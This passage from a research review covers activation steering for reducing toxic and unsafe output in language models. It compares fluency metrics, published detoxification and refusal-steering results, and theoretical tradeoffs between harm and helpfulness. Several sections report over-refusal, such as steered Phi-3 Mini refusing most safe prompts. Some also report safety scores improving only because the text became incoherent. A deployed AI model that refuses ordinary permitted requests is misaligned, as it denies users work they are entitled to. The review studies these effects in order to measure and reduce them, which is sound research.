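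Instruction tuning also helps explain the lack of correlation. The instruction-tuned models tended to write shorter texts with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, especially after fine-tuning on a concept. This raised the texts' perplexity, although the judge rated them more fluent.

### Why repetition scores well and varied prose badly

Macocco and colleagues list perplexities for five short texts from their experiments.

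| Text | Well formed? | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | No | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | Yes | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London and its population | Yes | 14.41 |
| A fairy-tale opening about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | Yes | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | Yes | 50.31 |

The only broken text has the lowest, and so best, perplexity. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model gives each further repetition a high probability, which lowers the perplexity. Suppose a text consists of the word "lamp" 20 times. The scoring model might give the first "lamp" a probability of 0.0001, the second 0.01 and the other 18 a probability of 0.9 each. The perplexity is then 2.2, compared with 10 for the sentence about soup.

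*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) compared ways of editing activations, using Llama 3.1 8B to score perplexity. The perplexity scores did not agree with separate ratings of coherence, and the paper attributes the mismatch to highly repetitive output. It reports the perplexity results but does not treat them as meaningful.

Repetition can lower a text's perplexity even when the text is grammatical. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) compares two explanations of why a program rated someone a good credit risk. One lists the factors in order of importance, repeating the same sentence pattern. The other connects the same factors in a short account. Both are grammatical, but the list is more tedious to read. Its perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B is 4.65, compared with 15.10 for the connected account.

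Good prose often contains words that are hard to predict. A Qwen3 8B model fine-tuned on sentences about socks was asked to describe a sound and wrote, "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Macocco and colleagues give this sentence, in which "whisper" and "sock" are hard to predict, as an example of how original writing can raise perplexity. The question about the sound of a carrot is also very short, so its unexpected word is averaged with few others and has a larger effect on the score.

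### When human readers disagreed with the scores

In an older detoxification study by Kwak and colleagues, perplexity directly conflicted with human readers' judgments. Their method, ADLM, adds a small trained block to GPT-2 so that toxic and non-toxic text produce clearly different activations. At each step, it computes token scores for both kinds of text and lowers the scores of tokens that suit the toxic kind better.

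ADLM's reduction in toxicity came with a large loss of fluency, as measured by perplexity. Plain GPT-2 scored 59.13, DExperts 95.58, ADLM 159.66 and GeDi 201.07. The paper reports that ADLM's perplexity was 109.05% higher than DExperts', but these scores give an increase of 67%.

Kwak and colleagues also asked 45 people to rate continuations by ADLM, DExperts and GeDi on scales from 1 to 5. The raters found ADLM's text more fluent and more grammatical than the other two methods' text, and saw no clear difference in how well the three stayed on topic. ADLM also had better perplexity than GeDi, but not than DExperts. The number of different words relative to length matched the raters' judgments more closely, at 0.62 for ADLM, 0.58 for DExperts and 0.32 for GeDi.

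The human study used only 20 prompts, with one randomly chosen continuation from each method, and the raters did not score plain GPT-2. It therefore supports a ranking of the three methods on those prompts, but can't show that ADLM left GPT-2's fluency intact. ADLM's average fluency score of 3.39 out of 5 is also modest, since 3 meant "limited" and 4 meant "understandable" on the raters' scale.

Still, there is good reason to expect such conflicts in safety research. When a prompt is full of insults, the scoring model assigns a high probability to more insults. Successfully steering the text away from harm therefore produces words the model rates as unlikely, which raises perplexity. Kwak and colleagues consider some increase inevitable on toxic prompts. They also concede that ADLM sometimes produces incoherent text to avoid toxicity, so its high perplexity probably reflects both the intended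 change in content and some real loss of fluency, which perplexity alone can't separate.

### Checking for repetition, length and meaning

Simple counts can reveal repetition that gets a good perplexity score. "Carrots are carrot", written six times, has 3 different words out of 18, a type-token ratio of 0.17. The question about the carrot has 6 out of 7, or 0.86. Researchers also calculate the same ratio for bigrams, which are two-word sequences. The repeated text has 3 distinct bigrams out of 17, or 0.18. A common word such as "the" can recur without lowering the bigram ratio, as long as the words around it change.

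These counts each cover a single text, so a model that gave every user the same well-written paragraph would pass them and might also have very low perplexity. Macocco and colleagues therefore also measured how similar a model's continuations were to one another, using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

Length needs a separate check because it affects perplexity. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation can change the score considerably. In an example from *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), a short Chinese sentence had a perplexity of 17.21, and adding a long string of nonsense words in front of it lowered the perplexity to 5.85. In the credit explanations, the first sentence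 of the list had a perplexity of 491.33 by itself. The figure dropped with every sentence that Cedro and Martens added, reaching 4.65 for the whole list.

Steering can easily change how much a model writes, which can distort perplexity. Perplexity may rise if an intervention cuts replies from 100 tokens to 20, even if every sentence reads as well as before, and it may fall if the intervention makes the model ramble. The type-token ratio also falls as texts grow, because longer texts have more chances to reuse words. Researchers can reduce both distortions by scoring the same number of tokens from each reply and reporting the original lengths.

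Perplexity and repetition can also go into one score. Cedro and Martens propose

fluency-diversity rate = (distinct bigrams)² / ln(perplexity)

where a higher value is better. The connected credit explanation, with 0.92 distinct bigrams and a perplexity of 15.10, scores 0.31. The list has only 0.62 distinct bigrams and scores 0.25, despite its much lower perplexity. The formula thus reverses the ranking that perplexity alone would give.

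But it can't detect text with no content. Cedro and Martens illustrated this problem with standard measures in general by writing an empty explanation, with statements such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". The empty explanation has 0.94 distinct bigrams and a perplexity of 17.37. The formula turns that perplexity into 0.31, the same as for the genuine explanation. Its type-token ratio is 0.58, not far below the genuine explanation's 0.64.

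Anyone who reads the empty explanation will see the problem at once, so a sample of the output needs reading even when the numbers look good. Choosing the sample at random and hiding the method from the reader, as in Macocco and colleagues' check, guards against picking flattering examples. The replies with the lowest and highest perplexities are also worth reading, since the lowest may be repetitive and the highest may be garbled or unusually well written.

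## How much fluency has been lost for how much harm reduction?

In published experiments, steering's effect on fluency ranges from almost no loss to total collapse. The range depends partly on the steering method and partly on the text researchers chose for measuring fluency. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 show both effects. All of them used small open models and reported harm, along with fluency or some other quality, before and after steering.

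### GPT-2 and the older methods

GPT-2, from 2019, is still a common test model because many of the older detoxification methods were built for it. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) compared several methods on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They took the 1,199 openings in RealToxicityPrompts that are meant to draw out highly toxic text, let the model continue each for up to 20 tokens, and scored the continuations with the Perspective API. They measured perplexity separately, on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2.

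Without steering, average toxicity was 0.415 and perplexity was 18.8. Activation Addition (2023) lowered toxicity by a fifth, to 0.332, and raised perplexity to 22.3. DExperts (2021) lowered toxicity to 0.149 but roughly tripled perplexity, to 58.2. These results are now mostly of historical interest, as examples of the trade-off that later researchers tried to improve.

Cho and colleagues proposed DAPI, a selective form of activation steering. They trained a classifier on GPT-2's activations to distinguish insults, identity-based hate, obscenity, threats and other toxic comments, which gave them a direction for each type. At every token, DAPI subtracts the direction closest to the current activations, unless the activations point away from all five. Toxicity fell to 0.089, while perplexity rose only from 18.77 to 18.78.

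The perplexity figure was measured on Wikipedia text, where DAPI seldom intervenes. When Cho and colleagues made it intervene at every token, perplexity rose to 21.9. The original figure therefore supports the claim that DAPI leaves encyclopaedia prose almost untouched, but it doesn't show how well GPT-2 writes when DAPI intervenes to reduce toxicity.

With DAPI, the share of distinct words in the continuations fell slightly, from 0.828 to 0.804. Four specialists compared continuations of 100 of the toxic openings and found DAPI's text about as natural as the unsteered model's. Cho and colleagues also tried the method at three earlier layers, where toxicity ranged from 0.356 to 0.164, yet all three measures of diversity were identical across those layers to four decimal places. Texts that differ so much in toxicity are unlikely to match so exactly in diversity, so some of these figures may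 be errors.

### Sparse autoencoders: GPT-2 collapses, Gemma mostly doesn't

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable subject. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran swearwords and slurs through such networks, noted which directions became active, and subtracted those directions from the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. At a strength of 1, the amount subtracted equals the direction's largest activation in the autoencoder's training data.

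They used the same 1,199 openings, but scored toxicity with an open classifier called Detoxify. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the fluency of 250 continuations from 0 to 2 instead of measuring perplexity, because perplexity can be unusually high on such hostile prompts.

When Goyal and colleagues subtracted a direction at every token in GPT-2's fifth layer, toxicity was close to zero at strengths of 2 and above. But the judge found nearly all the continuations incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, so the near-zero toxicity came from broken text. In Gemma, toxicity fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5, and fluency stayed close to its unsteered level. The difference could be due to Gemma's much larger size or to the different design of its autoencoders, and the experiments can't separate the two.

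Goyal and colleagues also tried steering only when the text triggered a toxicity direction. This largely preserved GPT-2's fluency but reduced toxicity less. Gemma's results were generally good, but one version of this selective steering made its text noticeably more incoherent at the highest strength.

Goyal and colleagues checked for wider damage by running seven standard language tests at the highest steering strength. The largest drops were about 6% for GPT-2, on a set of yes-or-no questions, and about 2% for Gemma, and they concluded that the models kept their general abilities. But GPT-2 kept its scores at a strength where it wrote almost nothing coherent. Tests of this kind usually compare the probabilities a model gives to listed answers, so the model never has to write a sentence. Steady scores are therefore weak evidence that a steered model can still write.

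### SafeSteer: the choice of harmless examples

In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) applied steering to harmful questions instead of toxic openings. They wanted the model to give a safe reply that stayed on the subject rather than refuse. They built a separate vector for each category of harm from examples of harmful and harmless text. They used GPT-4 to classify replies as safe or unsafe, and a reward model, trained to predict human ratings, to score coherence and helpfulness, typically from 0 to 4.

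The experiments used two sources of harmless text. For the first, GPT-4 changed each harmful question as little as possible to make it harmless. For example, a question about stealing through self-checkout machines became one about preventing such theft. The second was Alpaca, a public collection of varied, everyday instructions.

Steering reduced Llama 3 8B's unsafe replies to questions about physical harm from 80% to zero, whether the source was the rewritten questions or the everyday instructions. Coherence fell much more with the rewritten questions, from 2.93 to 1.95, than with the everyday instructions, from 2.98 to 2.52. On questions about adult content, unsafe replies fell from 87.5% to zero, while coherence fell by 1.01 with the rewritten questions and rose by 0.82 with the everyday instructions.

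These differences are large but imprecise. The unsteered model's coherence score on adult content was 2.45 in one comparison and 2.72 in the other, though steering should not affect this baseline. Each category also has only 50 questions in total.

The results for the older Llama 2 7B are more worrying. With everyday instructions as the harmless text, unsafe replies fell from 80% to zero in two categories, while helpfulness scores rose slightly and coherence scores fell by only 14% and 16%. Yet three of the four sample replies that Ghosh and colleagues print for this kind of vector are strings of disconnected words such as "the", "of" and "and". If these samples are typical of the scored replies, much of the safety gain came from broken text, and the quality scores barely reflected it.

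Steering sometimes reduced coherence less when Ghosh and colleagues checked the model's own replies and sorted the activations by whether each reply had been safe. With this sorting, Llama 3 8B's unsafe replies to questions about terrorism and organised crime from BeaverTails, a larger collection, fell from 85.3% to 7.3%, and coherence rose from 2.49 to 2.66. Without it, unsafe replies fell further, to 3.3%, but coherence dropped from 2.53 to 1.99. On the original questions about physical harm, coherence still fell to 1.92 with sorting.

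### CausalDetox: small losses until the text breaks

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steered only the heads that seemed most responsible for toxic text. For each head, they estimated how likely toxicity was to appear with the head's signal and disappear without it. They then added a steering vector to 5 to 36 heads, depending on the model.

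Wang and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on three sets of toxic sentences, 12 combinations in all. In every combination, toxicity fell by 10% to 49% and perplexity rose by no more than 16%. Fluency, which GPT-4o-mini again rated from 0 to 2, fell in seven combinations, rose in three and stayed the same in two. They describe fluency as preserved or slightly improved, which is generous given the seven declines, although many of the changes were within the reported variation.

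Two people also rated 60 texts per condition from Llama 3 8B without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184 and fluency from 1.89 to 1.79. The difference in toxicity is only three or four texts out of 60, so this check is consistent with the automatic scores but adds little certainty.

Stronger settings brought toxicity close to zero but severely degraded the text. For Mistral 7B with 18 steered heads, raising the strength from 2 to 5 lowered toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046, but perplexity rose from 9.5 to 71.8 and fluency fell from 1.79 to 0.30. Perplexity reflected the damage here, though it may not when a model repeats itself.

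### TIDE: steering by trial and error

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* presents TIDE, which alters the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens before the first layer. TIDE makes several slightly different random changes to these numbers, generates a continuation for each, and scores the continuations for toxicity. It then uses the scores to estimate which change would reduce toxicity most, and moves the embeddings that way. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the continuation scores below 0.5.

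On GPT-2 Large and the same 1,199 openings, TIDE lowered average toxicity from 0.495 to 0.122. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation out of three fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. The perplexity of the continuations, measured with the larger GPT-2 XL, rose by a third, from 4.13 to 5.53.

The last result follows largely from the method's design, since TIDE keeps adjusting the prompt until the Perspective API scores a continuation below 0.5, and the evaluation used the same classifier and threshold. A more informative check used Detoxify to compare TIDE with RAD, a decoding method that uses a learned toxicity score, at a setting with similar perplexity. On GPT-2, the worst continuation for each opening averaged 0.156 with TIDE and 0.209 with RAD when scored by Perspective, but 0.114 and 0.121 when scored by Detoxify, so most of TIDE's advantage disappeared. On Qwen3-4B, its advantage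 under Detoxify remained large, at 0.091 against 0.237. TIDE also took about seven times as long as RAD on GPT-2, averaging 4.4 seconds per prompt.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the working can contain harmful material even when the final answer is a refusal. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore judged both the working and the answer against 20 safety principles, such as privacy and child safety. They then steered three small reasoning models with a separate vector for each principle. Their method, adaptive multi-principle steering, applies a vector only when the model's current activation is closer to the average activation for unsafe examples than to that for safe ones.

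On about 2,000 new prompts, the number of unsafe final answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 360 to 203, and unsafe reasoning texts fell from 354 to 197. Li and colleagues measured lost accuracy on general reasoning problems, school arithmetic and MMLU, but did not report a fluency score. The DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy and had the best balance of harm reduction and accuracy among the three models. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's unsafe reasoning texts fell more, from 237 to 54, but it also lost more accuracy.

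The lack of a fluency score matters because a variant of the method, which applied steering repeatedly near the start of generation instead of once, could make the 7B model produce degenerate text that still received a favourable safety score. The accuracy results can't rule out similar damage in the main experiment, since an arithmetic problem may not trigger any of the vectors, leaving the model unsteered.

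### The results side by side

The table gives at least one result from each study. "Toxic openings" are a set of 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity is an average score from 0 to 1.

| Study | Model and method | Prompts used for harm | Harm, before → after | Fluency or other quality, before → after | Text used for the quality measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, Activation Addition | Toxic openings | Toxicity 0.415 → 0.332 | Perplexity 18.8 → 22.3 | Wikipedia |
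| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, DExperts | Toxic openings | Toxicity 0.415 → 0.149 | Perplexity 18.8 → 58.2 | Wikipedia |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, DAPI | Toxic openings | Toxicity 0.415 → 0.089 | Perplexity 18.77 → 18.78 | Wikipedia |
| Goyal and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder, strength 2 or more | Toxic openings | Toxicity falls to nearly 0 | Nearly all text becomes incoherent | Continuations of toxic openings |
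| Goyal and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder, strength 2.5 | Toxic openings | Toxicity falls to 0.11 | Judged fluency roughly unchanged | Continuations of toxic openings |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, SafeSteer, rewritten questions | Questions about physical harm | Unsafe replies 80% → 0% | Coherence 2.93 → 1.95 | Replies to harmful questions |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, SafeSteer, everyday instructions | Questions about physical harm | Unsafe replies 80% → 0% | Coherence 2.98 → 2.52 | Replies to harmful questions |
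| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, CausalDetox | Toxic sentences from ParaDetox | Toxicity 0.475 → 0.364 | Perplexity 13.0 → 13.4; judged fluency 1.47 → 1.37 | Output on toxic sentences |
| *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* | GPT-2 Large, DExperts | Toxic openings | Toxicity 0.495 → 0.460 | Perplexity 4.13 → 4.18 | Continuations of toxic openings |
| *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* | GPT-2 Large, TIDE | Toxic openings | Toxicity 0.495 → 0.122 | Perplexity 4.13 → 5.53 | Continuations of toxic openings |
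| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adaptive multi-principle steering | About 2,000 harmful and jailbreak prompts | Unsafe answers 360 → 203 | Keeps 97.7% of average accuracy | General test questions |

### What ordinary users would notice

Many of the quality scores in the last column, including all of SafeSteer's, were measured on responses to harmful or toxic prompts. Like higher perplexity, a lower score on these prompts can reflect the intended change in content as well as damage to the text.

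Most users rarely send harmful prompts. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 1,000 replies, a fault that appears only on harmful prompts then spoils at most one, while a fault that affects 2% of harmless prompts spoils about 20. SafeSteer's experiments used the vector for each test question's known category. An ordinary question belongs to none of the categories, so a developer would have to steer every reply or add a way to detect harmful requests. Ghosh and colleagues test neither approach on harmless questions.

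The results on harmless material are more encouraging, but none of them measures the quality of the free-form replies a user would read. DAPI barely changed how well the model predicted Wikipedia text, the sparse autoencoders caused only small drops on standard tests, and adaptive steering preserved most of one reasoning model's accuracy but less of another's.

Goyal and colleagues asked a steered, instruction-tuned Gemma model about the history of swearwords and the harm that slurs cause. These prompts are borderline because they are legitimate questions that contain offensive words. The researchers read the replies and judged that the model had kept its knowledge, although it censored or altered some of the words. They do not report how many replies were refusals or faulty.

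TIDE's tests included BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts that lead to little toxic text. The paper reports that TIDE balanced toxicity and perplexity better than rival methods on these prompts. This result matters because the published algorithm adjusts every prompt once, even a harmless one, before it checks whether toxicity is already below the threshold.

### Why the rows don't form a ranking

DExperts appears twice in the table, with the same model and the same openings. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, it removed 64% of the toxicity and tripled perplexity. In the comparison with TIDE, it removed 7% and raised perplexity by 1%. The perplexity figures measure different things, since one study used Wikipedia text and the other used the model's own continuations. But both studies scored toxicity with the Perspective API, and in both the model almost always chose the most likely token. Different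 strength settings or software might explain the gap in toxicity reduction. Even the unsteered model's toxicity differed between the studies, at 0.415 and 0.495.

Sampling temperature can also change perplexity more than steering does. A higher temperature makes a model pick less likely tokens more often. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the perplexity of unsteered GPT-2 Large from 4.13 to 7.66, a bigger rise than TIDE caused at 0.1. TIDE also raised perplexity more at the higher temperature, by 83% compared with 34% at the lower one.

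Changing the scoring model can reverse which of two generators has the lower perplexity. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* reports perplexities of 3.54 for unsteered Llama 3.1 8B and 4.28 for Qwen3-4B when a larger model from the same family scores each. When Qwen3-14B scores both, the perplexities are 4.46 for Llama and 4.09 for Qwen.

The harm figures have no common scale either. A toxicity score that falls from 0.415 to 0.149 can't be compared with a share of unsafe replies that falls from 80% to zero, because the prompts, judges and definitions of harm all differ. Each study also chose the settings at which it reported results, and a different steering strength would have given different harm and fluency figures.

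Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, but not all. The TIDE researchers tuned their method's settings on about 100 highly toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts but ran most rival methods with default settings, which may favour TIDE. Some comparisons also have no clear winner. In the same tests, DeStein, an activation-steering method, lowered GPT-2's average toxicity to 0.087, compared with 0.122 for TIDE, but its perplexity was higher, at 8.72 compared with 5.53.

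## Why does the cost rise with steering strength, and can benign prompts be spared?

Stronger steering usually prevents more harm but does more damage. In theory and in some experiments, the first increases in strength bring most of the safety, while later ones do most of the damage. Developers still tend to find a workable strength by trial and error, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out. To spare benign prompts, they can try to steer only harmful ones, but the result depends on how well the method distinguishes the two.

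Steering strengths can be compared only within one set-up, because activations are much longer vectors in some layers and models than in others. The same strength can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's length. Most of the papers below don't, so a strength of 2 in one can't be compared with a strength of 2 in another.

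### A cap on harm that falls quickly

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved one theorem about the benefit of activation steering and one about its cost. To measure the benefit, they class each of a model's possible answers to a prompt as aligned or misaligned and define a behaviour score B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. B is 1 if every answer is aligned and −1 if none is. The unsafe rate, which is the probability of a misaligned answer, equals (1 − B)/2, so a score of −0.5 means an unsafe rate of 75%.

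The theorem rests on two assumptions. One is that steering shifts the activations after the last layer by an amount proportional to the strength r. The other is that this shift favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, the gap between the scores of aligned and misaligned tokens widens steadily with strength. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, each unit of strength divides the odds of a misaligned answer by at least a constant factor. In terms of the behaviour score,

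B(r) ≥ tanh(k·r + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the score without steering and k is a slope that depends on the margin and the model. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. (The proof gives a slope half as large as the one in the theorem's statement, which doubles the strength needed but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged.)

With k = 1, each unit of steering strength divides the odds of a misaligned answer by at least e², or about 7.4. A model that starts at 75% unsafe has odds of 3 to 1. At a strength of 1, the odds are at most 0.41 to 1, an unsafe rate of at most 28.9%.

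### A cap on helpfulness that falls slowly at first

For the cost, Wolf and colleagues define helpfulness as the probability that the model gives the correct answer to a question unrelated to the behaviour they are steering. They again assume that the final shift is proportional to the strength. They also assume that its effect on the leading candidate answers is random, so that it is as likely to favour the correct answer over a given wrong one as the reverse. Helpfulness then has an upper limit:

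P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·a·(1 + c·r²))

P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering. The coefficient c sets how fast the limit falls, and a, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how tight the limit is. The table uses made-up constants. For harm, k = 1 and the starting behaviour score is −0.5. For helpfulness, P₀ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and a = 1.

| Strength | Highest possible unsafe rate | Highest possible helpfulness |
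|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 28.9% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.62 |

The first half unit of strength lowers the cap on harm by 22.5 points and the cap on helpfulness by about one. Raising the strength from 2 to 3 lowers the cap on harm by only 4.5 points and the cap on helpfulness by 13. If the real curves follow these caps, a developer should choose a strength between 0.5 and 2.

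The formula squares the steering strength because gains and losses in probability nearly cancel. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. Steering moves the gap between their scores by 0.5, and is equally likely to widen or narrow it. The probability becomes either 0.937 or 0.845, which averages 0.891, a loss of 0.009. If steering is twice as strong and moves the gap by 1, the probability becomes either 0.961 or 0.768, and the average loss is 0.036, four times as large.

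The theorem sets only an upper limit on helpfulness. Actual helpfulness could fall much faster, so the theorem doesn't show that weak steering reduces it only slightly. The limit can be too loose to show any loss. Wolf and colleagues found a to be 0.5 or less in their experiments. With a = 0.5, the limit in the example starts at 0.95, above the model's actual helpfulness of 0.90, and drops below 0.90 only at a strength of about 1.4. The limit also doesn't hold for every question, because steering will sometimes happen to favour the correct answer over all its rivals. It holds with a probability of 80% when ten tokens are in contention, and only 50% for a question with four options. The case that weak steering does little damage therefore depends on measurements and on the argument that gains and losses cancel.

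### If the side effects aren't random

The cancelling stops if steering consistently works against correct answers. In the two-answer example, if the shift always narrowed the gap, the loss would be 0.055 instead of 0.009 for a shift of 0.5, and 0.132 instead of 0.036 for a shift of 1. The loss would then grow roughly in proportion to strength from the start, so no range of strengths would leave helpfulness almost unchanged. The assumption would also fail if a vector consistently favoured correct answers, because helpfulness would then rise with strength and the cap would be wrong.

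To check the assumption, Wolf and colleagues measured how steering changed the scores of the ten most likely tokens relative to the correct answer's score on MMLU questions. The changes sometimes favoured the correct answer and sometimes went against it. They followed a roughly normal distribution whose spread grew in proportion to the steering strength.

But this check, like the theorem, covers only questions unrelated to the steered behaviour. A refusal vector directly affects questions such as how to kill a computer process, so the push towards refusal won't average out. Suppose a model refuses 5% of such borderline prompts, and each unit of strength multiplies the odds of refusal by 7.4, as in the harm example. Refusals would rise to 12.5% at a strength of 0.5, 28% at 1 and 74% at 2. Over-refusal can therefore grow as fast as the safety benefit, while accuracy on law or genetics questions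 barely changes.

### How well the theorems fit

Wolf and colleagues tested both theorems on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model towards refusing harmful instructions and rejecting racist statements. They steered the chat model, which already did both, in the opposite direction. They built each steering vector from 128 pairs of contrasting texts. They measured behaviour on 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements, and helpfulness on 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects: international law, medical genetics and high school computer science.

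The behaviour scores followed an S-shaped curve and changed sign by a strength of 2.5. The probability of a correct answer peaked near a strength of zero and fell on both sides in a roughly parabolic curve. The theorem covers only one token, but the chat model's scores had a similar shape on HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose answers take many tokens. Wolf and colleagues also ran parts of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

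These results support the shape of the curves more than their size. Wolf and colleagues fitted the constants in the theoretical curves to the data. The fitted slope for behaviour was between 0.5 and 3, while a separate estimate from the model's activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. They attribute the gap to the range of steering strengths used for the separate estimate, which was wider than the range where behaviour changes most. On harmful instructions, the models always chose the most likely token, so the response to each prompt switched from one behaviour to the other at a particular strength. The smooth curve came from averaging over 100 prompts that switched at different strengths, whereas the theorem describes a gradual change in the probabilities for a single prompt.

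The assumption that steering favours every aligned answer is also hard to satisfy. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works less reliably when the example pairs used to build a vector give different directions, or when activations for the two kinds of example overlap. Wolf and colleagues prove a weaker version of their theorem that allows some misclassified answers, but it holds only up to a certain steering strength. Their claim that strong enough steering can guarantee an aligned response to any attack depends on the stricter assumption.

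That claim also doesn't account for incoherent text, because the behaviour score covers only aligned and misaligned answers. In the detoxification experiments, toxicity fell close to zero at the strongest settings largely because the models had stopped writing coherent sentences.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

The costs rose much more abruptly when O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after the model's sixth layer. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and noted which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They tested candidates on 250 prompts and chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals.

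They steered by clamping this feature, or setting it to a fixed value at every token whatever the prompt. They compared two clamp values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The unsafe and safe prompts in the table come from WildGuard's test set, except for XSTest's safe prompts, which look harmful. The multi-turn attacks build up to a harmful request over several messages.

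| Measure | Unsteered | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

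Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 added about 5 points to refusals of unsafe prompts and 28 points to refusals of safe ones. It also halved the score on GSM8K's school arithmetic and left the MMLU score closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to the original score. If the MMLU loss had grown with the square of the clamp value, it would have risen from 10 points at 10 to about 15 at 12, but it rose to 33. This isn't a direct test of the theorem, because clamping replaces a feature's value instead of adding a vector, and the model's output mostly began to change only above 10. It does show that a small increase past a workable setting can greatly increase over-refusal and lower benchmark scores.

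O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lost accuracy. On MMLU, the steered model strongly preferred option C. When they instead amplified a feature related to philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, accuracy could fall even further. In one reply, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage seems to come from forcing a feature to be active all the time rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. The system prompt's small effect on accuracy also supports this explanation, though the prompt made the model refuse more than half of XSTest's safe prompts.

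The experiment gave similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, but refusals of safe ones also rose, from 3.1% to 11.9%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. Because benign prompts don't need refusal steering, O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier suspects that the prompt is harmful.

### Using a trigger

Selective methods of this kind need a trigger, a test that decides whether to steer. The test often uses the model's own activations. Researchers first obtain a reference direction from example prompts, much as they build a steering vector. For each new prompt, the software measures how closely the model's activation points along that direction, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The software steers the reply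 only if the similarity is above a threshold.

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) computes its reference direction from harmful prompts alone, subtracting the average activation for prompts the model answers from the average for prompts it refuses. It averages the cosine similarity with this direction over all layers and steers when the result is above zero. It steers by adding two vectors. One promotes refusal and fades as the reply goes on, while the other promotes explanations and safe alternatives and grows stronger. The aim is to replace curt refusals with more useful ones.

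This trigger detects whether the model is inclined to refuse, not whether the prompt is harmful, so it may miss a harmful prompt that the model is about to answer. That limits how much harm ALTSTEER can prevent, and its refusal rates on harmful prompts indeed stayed close to those of the unsteered models.

SCANS (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) chooses the direction of steering for each prompt. It adds an agreeable opening such as "Sure" to the prompt and measures how the activation changes between the end of the prompt and the end of the opening. If the change resembles the average change for harmful prompts, SCANS steers towards refusal. Otherwise, it steers away from refusal, which is meant to correct the over-refusal of models such as Llama 2 Chat.

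SCANS therefore steers every prompt, even a plain exam question. This may explain why Llama 2 7B Chat lost 6.7 points on MMLU and its perplexity on WikiText rose from 7.76 to 9.32. Two models with 13 billion parameters lost less than one point on MMLU. The choice of layer has a much larger effect. When Cao and colleagues steered the early layers of Llama 2 7B Chat instead of the middle ones, perplexity rose to 2,946.

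### Keeping benign activations still

AlphaSteer has no separate yes-or-no trigger. Instead of adding the same vector to every activation, it computes the vector from the activation itself:

h′ = h + αΔh

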